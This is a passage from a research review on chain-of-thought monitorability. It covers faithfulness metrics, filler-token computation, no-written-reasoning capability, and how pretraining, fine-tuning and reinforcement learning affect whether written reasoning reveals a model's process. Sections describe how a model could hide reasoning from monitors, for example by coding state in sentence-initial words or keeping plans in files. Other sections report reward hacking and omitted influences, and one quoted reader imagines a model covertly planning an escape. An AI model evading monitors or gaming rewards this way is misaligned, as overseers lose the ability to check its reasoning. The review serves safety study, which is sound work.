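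The argument holds only if the model has to write out the part of its reasoning that the monitor is looking for. A model planning something harmful might need to write out a long calculation but not its reason for doing the calculation. Korbak and colleagues accept that, even on hard tasks, the text might contain only benign-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning at all.

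### Needed text that leaves things out

Bürger and colleagues tested whether needed text reports what influenced the answer. In one of their tasks, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. They ran each case many times with a particular fact in the prompt and many times with that sentence removed. From the rates of correct diagnosis they calculated

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

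where p₁ is the rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it. R is the smallest share of the correct responses that the fact can have influenced. A language model then judged how often the written reasoning in those responses actively used the fact, and the monitorability score is that share divided by R, up to a maximum of 1. If a model diagnosed a patient correctly 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% when not (invented numbers), R would be 20%. If only 2% of the correct responses used the patient's sex in their reasoning, the score would be 0.1.

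To rule out rationalisation, the researchers kept only cases where the model gave the right diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer at once. They also dropped facts that made little difference. In the remaining cases, the patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct responses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) had influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning, and both scores were close to zero. On a second medical task with 48 possible diseases, the reasoning also under-reported the influence of age and sex. When guessing an Olympic athlete's sport, the model showed no statistically significant failure.

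The researchers tested whether the model took the two thyroid facts into account only at the end, in a single pass, after using its text for other work such as interpreting the laboratory values. They took reasoning written without the fact, stopped at the point where the model's answer had settled, and added the fact to the prompt while holding the reasoning and its activations fixed. The answer moved by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must have acted while the model was writing, as the professor's hint seems to have done in Macar and colleagues' experiments.

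Bürger and colleagues conclude that "necessary" is too coarse a term, and rank cases by what the model needs the text for:

- Level 0: possibly nothing, since the model may be able to answer without it.
- Level 1: reaching the answer.
- Level 2: handling the particular thing that the monitor is looking for.
- Level 3: handling it over a number of consecutive passes devoted mainly to that thing.

They found failures at the first three levels. They think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested the last level, and they expect monitoring to work there if the run of passes is long enough. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, because a patient's sex can shift a diagnosis a little at a time, while a plan with many dependent steps needs sustained work devoted to it.

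The experiments were limited to models with at most 31 billion parameters and to harmless influences. Removing a sentence changes the wording of the prompt, which can shift answers by itself, although the researchers required an effect across more than five patients to guard against this. The score does not penalize over-reporting, so a model that always listed all 22 facts as influential would get full marks even though its reports would give a monitor no information.

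### Computing over meaningless tokens

A model might also use the extra forward passes that writing provides, even if the text it writes is uninformative. Lanham and colleagues' 2023 test with dots found no benefit, but nobody had trained that model to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers, with 34 million parameters and four layers, to use them.

In the main task, 3SUM, the model gets a list of digit pairs and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in both positions, ignoring tens. For the inputs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in each position. One way to solve the task is to write down the sum of every two inputs, six sums in this case, and check whether a third input brings any of them to zero.

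The six sums don't depend on one another, so the model doesn't need to write them out. One layer can compute a different sum at each of six dots. The next layer can check at every dot at once whether a third input brings the sum to zero, and the pass that produces the answer only has to look for a dot where the check succeeded. The models trained with dots solved 3SUM perfectly, while models trained without them did far worse on the longer problems, even with five times as many training steps.

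The dots did not remove the serial limit. Every dot is the same token, so writing one sends no result back to the first layer. Dots let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't add layers. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with any reasonable (polynomial) number of dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. It would still fail on a long enough list of cup rearrangements.

Learning to use the dots was also difficult, because the models needed training examples whose written steps were independent, like the six sums. Examples in which later steps depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, did not teach the skill. This suggested that ordinary training was unlikely to teach it, though Pfau and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently.

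Larger models such as DeepSeek V3 now benefit from filler without such specialised training. *Reading Between the Dots* also found that the activations at filler positions encode intermediate steps of the computation and causally affect the answer. Its method recovered intermediate values from those activations without labelled examples. Someone with access to the model's activations may therefore be able to read intermediate steps that don't appear in the text.

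OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also does better on hard problems when the prompt includes filler. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that the model solved 77% of a set of competition mathematics problems with no written reasoning, and about 12 percentage points more when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 500. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was about 4 points. The same filler did not help on every task, and even ten numbers lowered the score on one numerical test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

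### Reasoning encoded in the wording

Filler leaves the serial limit in place because it carries no information, but text containing a hidden code could get around that limit. Suppose the model tracking the ball wrote an ordinary-looking paragraph about the puzzle and began each sentence with "so", "thus", "hence", "then" or "now", depending on which of the five cups held the ball. A human reader would see only a slightly repetitive style. On its next pass, the model could read the ball's position from the connecting word, apply one more rearrangement and choose the next word to match. This is encoded reasoning, and it would give the model the full benefit of written steps. As with the disguised list of Catalan numbers, the text would be useless to a monitor even though the model needed it to reach the answer.

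The necessity argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that people can read what the model writes. Korbak and colleagues, like Levy and colleagues, find one in the ordinary language that models learn from. They describe readable reasoning as the default for current models, not a guarantee. Training that rewards only correct answers gives models no incentive to keep using ordinary language, and they cite earlier work in which such training led language models away from readable English.

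A model using such a code must also choose words for their hidden values while keeping its sentences natural, which takes close control over its reasoning text. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier reasoning models had little such control. By December, AISI had found some improvement, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty keeping it out over tens of thousands of words. Leaving out a topic on request is also much easier than using a code without being asked to.

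There is little sign so far that models use a code in their written reasoning to reach their answers. Paraphrasing the reasoning would destroy most codes, but when it lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' tests, the reason seems to be that it removed ordinary expressions of doubt. Astra scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on tests of encoding and decoding hidden messages without written reasoning, although it was far better at most other things.

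### How much models can do without writing

Researchers measure how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought (no-CoT) by making it answer immediately and seeing how hard the problems can get before it fails. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff compare different kinds of problem by how long each would take a person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time. They found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year, and estimated it at about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Their median forecast was that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

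Astra passed it in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tests, with a prompt telling the model to give its final answer at once, and confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens. Some of the scores are:

| Problems, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
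| ARC-AGI-1 (pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The look-ups included chains of ten, and Astra made no errors. Its success on so many tests made the horizon hard to estimate, because the method needs problems that the model fails. It fits a curve

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

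where P is the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time t, h is the horizon and s is how steeply success falls as problems get longer. The real data alone put h at 2.5 hours, with almost no upper bound. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of problems, taking people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. That brought h down to 18.7 minutes. Leaving out the tests that Astra had nearly perfected, with no imaginary ones added, gave 9.2 minutes. Their own judgement is that the figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour.

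Astra has a horizon of 19 minutes but is not reliable on problems of that length. With the fitted s of about 0.55, its success rate reaches 80% only on problems that take a person a minute and a half or less, though it is still 22% on three-hour problems. The horizon also varies widely by subject, from 15 seconds on one kind of number puzzle to more than two hours on a test of spotting sabotage from an agent's actions.

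AISI measured the same ability using mathematics alone. 凤凰网 reports that Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The most for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model took. An earlier AISI estimate for Astra, cited in the September study, was 30 minutes. The exact number is uncertain, but both groups found an increase of at least several times over previous models. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

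The time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor guide to how many operations the network performs in sequence. A student's 40 minutes include slow arithmetic and false starts, while a network can recall a standard technique at once and try several approaches in parallel. Astra's result therefore shows that many problems people would call hard fall within the serial limit, so a model may not need to write out steps to solve them. It doesn't show that the limit has risen as much as the horizon has. Astra's partly repeated layers may have raised the limit somewhat, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes of architecture both improve reasoning without written steps.

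OpenAI treats no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing a chain of thought, as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and a monitor can read it. But the monitor would then be relying on the model's tendency to write its reasoning out, and harmless-looking text would be weak evidence that the model had done no other reasoning.

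Readers of the September study disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that even four minutes of planning is enough for a model to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to look for a route, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning against good monitors, but found the trend very worrying. Repetition alone would not produce a long plan, because the serial limit means that a plan with enough dependent steps has to pass through something the model writes. That could be its reasoning, but it could also be a file, a code comment or any other output that the model later reads back.

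## Whether the measures of faithfulness agree

Researchers have tested written reasoning by cutting it short, planting errors in it, adding hints to the prompt and erasing knowledge from the model. They usually report each result as a measure of faithfulness. But the tests often rank models and texts differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property.

### Changing the text or changing the model

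Sun and colleagues count early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing, filler tokens and hints as contextual tests, because they change the prompt or the written steps. Unlearning is a parametric test, because it changes the knowledge stored in the weights. Post-hoc reasoning that accurately states the facts behind an answer would fail the early answering test but could pass the unlearning test.

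The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. When Zaman and Srivastava applied filler tokens and unlearning to reasoning that omitted a hint, the Llama models generally passed unlearning more often than filler tokens, while Gemma 3 4B did better on filler tokens and worse on unlearning. (Part of the gap for Llama 3 8B arose because it often wrote empty or broken reasoning after a hint.)

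### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Each one gives the model a specially made input and checks whether its outputs fit together, without looking at what happened inside the network. They call this property self-consistency and consider it necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model could use one set of weights to answer and another to explain, and still have learned to make its explanations match its answers.

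This is a strong objection to treating a good score as proof that the text describes how the model reached its answer, but a weaker one to tests of necessity. If altering a step changes the answer, the step influenced that answer, whichever weights were involved.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares each input token's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. They estimate a token's contribution by hiding different combinations of tokens and recording how the output changes. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of contributions, which runs from −1 to 1. If "24%" and "30%" contributed most to the answer to the Huhulian question but other words contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low. They accept that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's workings.

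They then ran eight tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, using 100 questions per task. One task, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the shares of reasoning texts that five of the tests counted as faithful on that task:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | 1% | 38% | 1% | 100% |
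| Early answering | 53% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| Filler tokens | 57% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Adding mistakes | 58% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | 47% | 71% | 99% | 100% |

The chat version of Llama 2 scores much higher for faithfulness than the original on the hint test, but lower on the early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes tests.

GPT-2 scores 0% on some tests and 100% on others because this small, old model hardly reacts to any edit. Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes require the answer to change, so GPT-2 fails all three. It passes paraphrasing, which requires the answer to stay the same, and the hint test, which a model also passes if the hint has no effect.

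With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, and repeated runs of the existing tests gave quite different results. The models were also weak, getting between 32% and 42% of the e-SNLI questions right with written reasoning, when guessing would give 33%. But the disagreement persists with newer models. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 51% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 54% of those from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated tests that each passed half the explanations.

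### Cases where researchers know the truth

When the metrics disagree, some of them must be wrong about faithfulness, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to find out by constructing explanations whose faithfulness they knew. Suppose they edit one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France, and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies answer No when asked whether Paris is the capital. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

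A good metric, applied to the first copy, should give the Berlin explanation a higher score than the London one. The share of pairs that a metric ranks correctly is its diagnosticity:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ F(uᵢ) > F(vᵢ) ]

Here F is the metric's score, uᵢ and vᵢ are the faithful and unfaithful explanations in pair i, and the bracket equals 1 when the faithful one scores higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four kinds of question, making most of the edits by stating the new fact in the prompt. In the February 2025 version of the paper, no metric beat guessing on every task with both models. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no metric significantly beat guessing with either model. The filler tokens metric ranked 82% of the fact-checking pairs correctly for Qwen2.5 but only 28% for Gemma 2, which is worse than guessing. Paraphrasing was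 the most reliable metric, significantly beating guessing in five of eight measurements. The ranking of the metrics may depend on the editing method, since it changed when the researchers edited Qwen2.5's weights instead of its prompt.

The results depended heavily on the form of the score. The filler-token test scored 0.82 for Qwen2.5, but only 0.008 when it gave just a yes-or-no verdict. A yes-or-no test usually gives both explanations the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, so the low score came mostly from ties rather than from ranking the wrong explanation higher. The form of the score matters less for other purposes. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored each of its interventions in three ways and found correlations of at least 0.67 between the three scores.

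Some of the metrics' failures may come from unsuccessful edits. An edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one, but on the analogy questions this happened less than half the time. The edits worked better on the multi-step questions, so unsuccessful edits are less likely to explain the metrics' failures there.

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, designed tasks whose outputs reveal which intermediate computations must have produced them, so they didn't have to edit models. (Similarly, an answer of 6% to the Huhulian question would suggest that the model had used 20% instead of 24%.) This gave them 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most metrics did little better than guessing and got worse on longer chains. The best AUC was 0.70 for judging whole chains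 and 0.59 for judging single steps, from two different metrics, and neither metric's success carried over to the other setting. This is the most direct evidence that the metrics fall short, though it covers only tasks where the output reveals the computation.

Other comparisons rely on people's judgements. Shen (2026), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, compared eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning and found detection harder in subjects that need a lot of knowledge and with more advanced models. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that detection by metrics fails when the model's answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges applies to both studies, so these failures may be partly due to errors in the human labels.

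### Measuring the flow of information

Jia and colleagues built measures of sufficiency, completeness and necessity that work on any task without a planted hint. To measure sufficiency, which is whether an outside reader could get the answer A from the reasoning C, they give C to a separate model q and measure how uncertain q remains about A, written H_q(A | C).

For the other two conditions, they block some of the model's attention while it answers. Normally the answer can draw on both the prompt P and the reasoning, which gives the probabilities p(A | P, C). Blocking its attention to the prompt gives p(A | C), and blocking its attention to the reasoning gives p(A | P). They then compare these probabilities:

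direct effect = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

necessity = KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. As an invented example, suppose the model normally gives D a probability of 90%, which falls to 80% without the prompt and 50% without the reasoning. With all other answers grouped together, the direct effect is about 0.04 and the necessity about 0.37, which suggests that the answer depends mainly on the reasoning.

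The mask blocks only the direct route from the prompt to the answer. The model computed the activations for the reasoning with the prompt in view, and it can still attend to them when it answers. A hint could therefore affect the answer through those activations without appearing in the text, and the direct effect would not include that influence.

Their second method uses gradients, which show how much the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token's input numbers. If gₜ is the size of that response for token t, then

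prompt share = Σ_{t in P} gₜ / Σₜ gₜ

reasoning share = Σ_{t in C} gₜ / Σₜ gₜ

A low prompt share is meant to indicate completeness, and a high reasoning share is meant to indicate necessity. The two measures are not independent, because the prompt, reasoning and answer shares add up to 1. Each share is also a sum over tokens, so longer reasoning could have a higher share just because it is longer.

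To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. The acknowledgement rate was 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency measure and both gradient measures. On the KL measure of necessity, the 14-billion-parameter model scored as more faithful, and the difference was statistically significant.

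Jia and colleagues conclude that the KL measure of necessity is unreliable on its own. But acknowledgement of the hint may be the wrong standard for judging that measure. A model that openly follows a hint can copy the hinted letter straight from the prompt, so blocking its reasoning might hardly change the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had found that QwQ-32B's text named the cue but probably did little to produce the answer. The comparison also involves only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them as expected.

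When a model is almost certain of its answer, the KL measure of direct effect can also differ between cases where blocking the prompt has practically the same effect. Suppose the model normally gives D a probability of nearly 100%, and blocking the prompt cuts this to 0.1% in one case and 0.01% in another. D has become very unlikely in both cases, but the divergence is about 6.9 in the first and 9.2 in the second. Reinforcement learning often makes models this certain, so Jia and colleagues rely mainly on gradients for trained models. They present all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of cause.

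### Training on one measure and checking the others

If two metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun and colleagues tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, scored them with one metric, and selected the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chains or to prefer them to the lowest-scoring ones, and measured how its scores changed on all the metrics.

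The models were Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions came from OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic). The six metrics were early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing, filler tokens, CC-SHAP and the unlearning test. The researchers did not train on CC-SHAP because it was too slow to compute.

| Trained on | Checked on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four tests that alter the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
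| Unlearning | The five contextual metrics | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| One of the four tests that alter the text | Another of the four | 96 of 144 (67%) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of faithfulness are linked, but that training on the parametric metric gives more consistent gains. Their counts barely support this difference. To get 47 of 55, they excluded Llama 3.1 8B trained by imitation on LogiQA because its contextual scores were exceptionally poor. They did not exclude the same setting when counting in the other direction. Including it gives 48 of 60, or 80%, which is slightly lower than the 83% in the other direction.

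The sizes of the gains are better evidence that the measures agree. Training on unlearning improved early answering and filler tokens scores in every case counted, and the gains were about 83% and 86% as large as those from training on those metrics directly. Training on the other metrics improved unlearning scores, on average, by 21% to 83% as much as training on unlearning directly, depending on the metric and dataset. But training on unlearning made paraphrasing scores worse in four of six cases on OpenBookQA.

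The success rate was lowest among the four tests that alter the text, although they seem the most alike. Training on the adding-mistakes test lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on paraphrasing if its answer stays the same when the text changes, but on the other three tests if its answer changes. The same conflict explains GPT-2's scores.

Two scores that rise together may not measure the same thing, because better reasoning could improve several scores at once. Training on these metrics also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average. The gains in the scores were small, averaging 0.013 for imitation training and 0.020 for preference training on scales that run from −1 or 0 up to 1.

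The texts that improved most on one kind of metric were mostly not the ones that improved most on the other. Of the 20 texts with the largest gains on the unlearning test, at most three were also in the top 20 for any one of the four tests that alter the text. Many of the largest contextual gains came from reasoning that fitted its answer better. In one example, Qwen2.5 originally wrote that the benefits of a spa trip "might not directly equate to general health improvement", but then chose the trip as a good way to improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which the question had linked to health. The new text agrees with the answer, but Parcalabescu and Frank call this kind of agreement self-consistency and distinguish it from faithfulness.

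### What one percentage can show

A published faithfulness percentage is the share of a particular set of texts that passed a particular test. Llama 2 7B scored 1% with hints and 58% with added mistakes on the same task, and neither figure is the share of its reasoning that is faithful. DeepSeek-R1 is reported to acknowledge hints 39% of the time. Young criticises such reports for implying that faithfulness is an objective property of a model, when the figure also depends on who or what classifies the texts. Measures taken inside the network also depend on researchers' choices, such as which layers to measure. Wang and colleagues found that their measure could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

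The measured rate of faithfulness depends as much on which texts are tested as on which test is used. Hint tests usually count only answers that the hint changed, and the unlearning test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning. A percentage from either set may not hold for the model's other answers.

A low percentage can still show that a particular failure happens. If a hint reliably changes an answer and the text never mentions it, the text has left out a cause, whatever the other tests find. A high percentage is evidence against only the failure the test is designed to detect, on questions like the ones it used. Percentages are also useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same test and questions, as long as the versions don't differ in something else that affects the result, such as how often the model corrects a planted error.

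## How training changes the faithfulness of reasoning

Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can show how that stage changed its reasoning. Developers usually build a reasoning model in three stages. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token in a large amount of text, fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts.

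### Learning to use a step or skip it

Worked solutions written by people contain slips, and a solution with a wrong line in the middle can still end with the right answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* tests what a model learns from such text. The researchers trained small three-layer transformers from scratch on two million lines of arithmetic like this one:

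2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The first expression is the prompt, the second is the written step, and the last number is the answer. Numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, so 18 − 19 gives 96.

The researchers then added errors to some of the training lines. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the first two numbers in the prompt with a random number, and with probability ε₂ they did the same to the first number in the step. They did not change the answer, so a line could be "2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96", where the answer is correct for the prompt but not for the step.

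A model can learn to predict these answers in two ways:

- Stepwise reasoning: the answer is always the value of the written step, whatever the prompt. On the line above, the model would answer 21.
- Skip-step reasoning: the answer is always the value of the prompt, whatever the written step. The model would answer 96.

Both methods give the same answer on lines without errors, so error-free data favours neither, but the models still learned stepwise reasoning from it. When the researchers replaced the number in a model's own step with a random one, the answer nearly always changed. This was still true when the training steps contained a few errors, but once ε₂ passed a threshold, changing the step quickly stopped affecting the answer. Past that threshold, the models also often wrote a wrong step and then the right answer.

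The threshold depended on the error rate in the prompts and was generally higher than that rate, so the models kept using the steps even when the prompt was a slightly better guide to the answer. The researchers attributed this to a bias in training towards simpler rules, since computing the answer takes one operation from the step but two from the prompt. When the prompts required three operations, the models began skipping the steps only at a higher rate of errors in the steps.

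A single model could also change its method during training. When 1% of prompts and 10% of steps in the training data contained errors, the model first learned to reason stepwise. Later in training, it spread its guesses almost evenly over all 97 numbers when the prompt and the step disagreed. By the end, it was computing the answer from the prompt. Training improved its predictions of the training text throughout, but also made its answer independent of the written step.

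The middle phase shows that next-token prediction alone can teach a network to detect a step that doesn't fit the prompt. Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS 20B was doing something similar when it stopped relying on altered numbers.

Another experiment tested whether models skip steps when a shortcut is available, using problems of the form (a − b) × c with numbers that wrap around to 0 after 37. If c is 0, for example, the answer is 0 whatever the result of the subtraction. The researchers conclude that models rely less on the subtraction step when c is 0, 2 or 19, because changing the step then changes the answer less often. But the same would happen in a model that always used the step. Averaged over those three values of c, it would keep its answer about 52% of the time, compared with less than 6% for any other value. The experiment therefore doesn't show that shortcuts make models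 skip steps.

These networks are tiny, and each problem has only one step. The main experiment shows that errors in training text are enough to produce a model that writes steps it doesn't use. It doesn't show how often this happens in a large model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that long fine-tuning on worked solutions may make reasoning less faithful, and they leave reinforcement learning to later work.

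### Better pretraining and control over the text

In November 2026, OpenAI reported how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: how capable a model is without a chain of thought (no-CoT capability), and how well it can shape its reasoning text when told to (controllability).

The usual measure of the quality of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better:

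perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ )

Here T is the number of tokens in a text and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. At 50%, the perplexity is 2.

OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. This is expected, because ordinary text often gives a result without the working, and a model predicts such text better if it can do the working within a single forward pass. The trend is hard to avoid because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, and a developer who gave that up would make the model worse at almost everything.

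Controllability is easier to change, and the evidence on it is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of it with more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The share of reasoning texts that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across frontier models. The models often wrote that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

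In that study, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, by more than a factor of ten. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the earlier one covers a single small model and a narrow set of tasks, but they do mean that different kinds of reinforcement learning can have different effects.

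OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. This is a reasonable forecast of what models will be able to do, but neither proxy measures what a model leaves out without being told to. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information on request.

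A model with low scores on both proxies could still fail a hint test, because it can follow a professor's suggestion with very little no-CoT capability and leave the suggestion out of its written reasoning without deliberate control.

### Fine-tuning on answers alone

Before reasoning models became common, developers often adapted a model to a subject by fine-tuning it on questions and short answers. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested how this affected the steps a model writes when asked to reason. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, commonsense and mathematics questions. Only the mathematics examples included worked steps, because training on the mathematics answers alone had not improved the models.

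Lobo and colleagues then used three of Lanham and colleagues' tests, in which they cut part of the model's written reasoning, reworded it, or replaced it with filler, at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length. After Llama was fine-tuned on one of the medical sets or on the commonsense set, cutting the reasoning or replacing it with filler generally changed its answers less often. Fine-tuning had minimal effect on the results for the two GPT models. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller changes to their weights to learn a new task.

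This training weakens the link between the steps and the answer, probably because every example rewards going straight from the question to the answer. The reasoning itself also got worse. On a question about a man with a painful eye, the original Llama discussed his contact lenses, his asthma and his job. After fine-tuning, it repeated in step after step that he was complaining of pain or blurry vision and that this was serious.

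Cutting seven repetitions down to two removes no information, so the answer should stay the same even if the model uses the text. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that has stopped using its written reasoning from one that still uses it but has written nothing useful. Accuracy with written reasoning also fell in many cases. The study is good evidence that fine-tuning on answers can make the text useless as an account of the reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether the model stopped using the text or the text stopped containing anything useful.

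### What rewarding answers encourages

Reinforcement learning on outcomes also grades only the answer, but the model writes its reasoning during training and learns which texts lead to a reward. In the version that Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use, the model makes a group of G attempts at the same question. Each attempt then gets an advantage

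Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/G) Σⱼ Rⱼ

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the model answers the Huhulian question eight times and gets it right six times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75. If the model was right more often when it wrote out the multiplication, training will make it write out the multiplication more often. On problems where written steps help, training therefore encourages the model to write useful steps and to use them.

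Now suppose the prompt included the professor's remark, and all six right attempts followed it, but only three mentioned it. All six still have an advantage of 0.25. The reward depends only on the answer, so an attempt gets no extra reward for reporting what influenced it. Training could even make such reports rarer if they took up space or occurred more often with wrong answers.

Training also gives models no incentive to use their written reasoning on problems they can solve without it, such as many of the puzzles in Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' experiment.

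Other results are more favourable. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can make reasoning easier to monitor as a by-product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward could not depend on the reasoning text. The model mentioned hacks (ways of earning the reward without doing the task) about as often at the end of training as at the start. In a comparable run where the reward could depend on the text, such mentions became much rarer.

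Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader does not fully prevent training from distorting it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, the output depends on the reasoning that precedes it. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, attempts that contain it will earn more reward, and training will reinforce the reasoning along with the output.

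### When the reward favours something else

Rewards used in practice are often flawed, because nobody can check everything that matters about an output. Yan and Hewitt built three tasks to test whether a model's reasoning reveals that it has learned to exploit a flaw. For each task, they trained one copy of a model on the true reward and another on a flawed reward, using the same prompts. The models were GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B.

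One task was to stay within a word limit, and the flawed reward went only to responses that exceeded it. Another was to write programs, and the flawed reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all. In the last task, the model had to divide one point between a response by Gemini and a response by Claude that people had liked equally. If s is the share it gave to Gemini, the two rewards simplify to

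true reward = 1 − |s − 0.5|

flawed reward = 1 − |s − 0.9|

An even split earns 1 under the true reward and 0.6 under the flawed one. Giving Gemini 0.9 earns 0.6 and 1.

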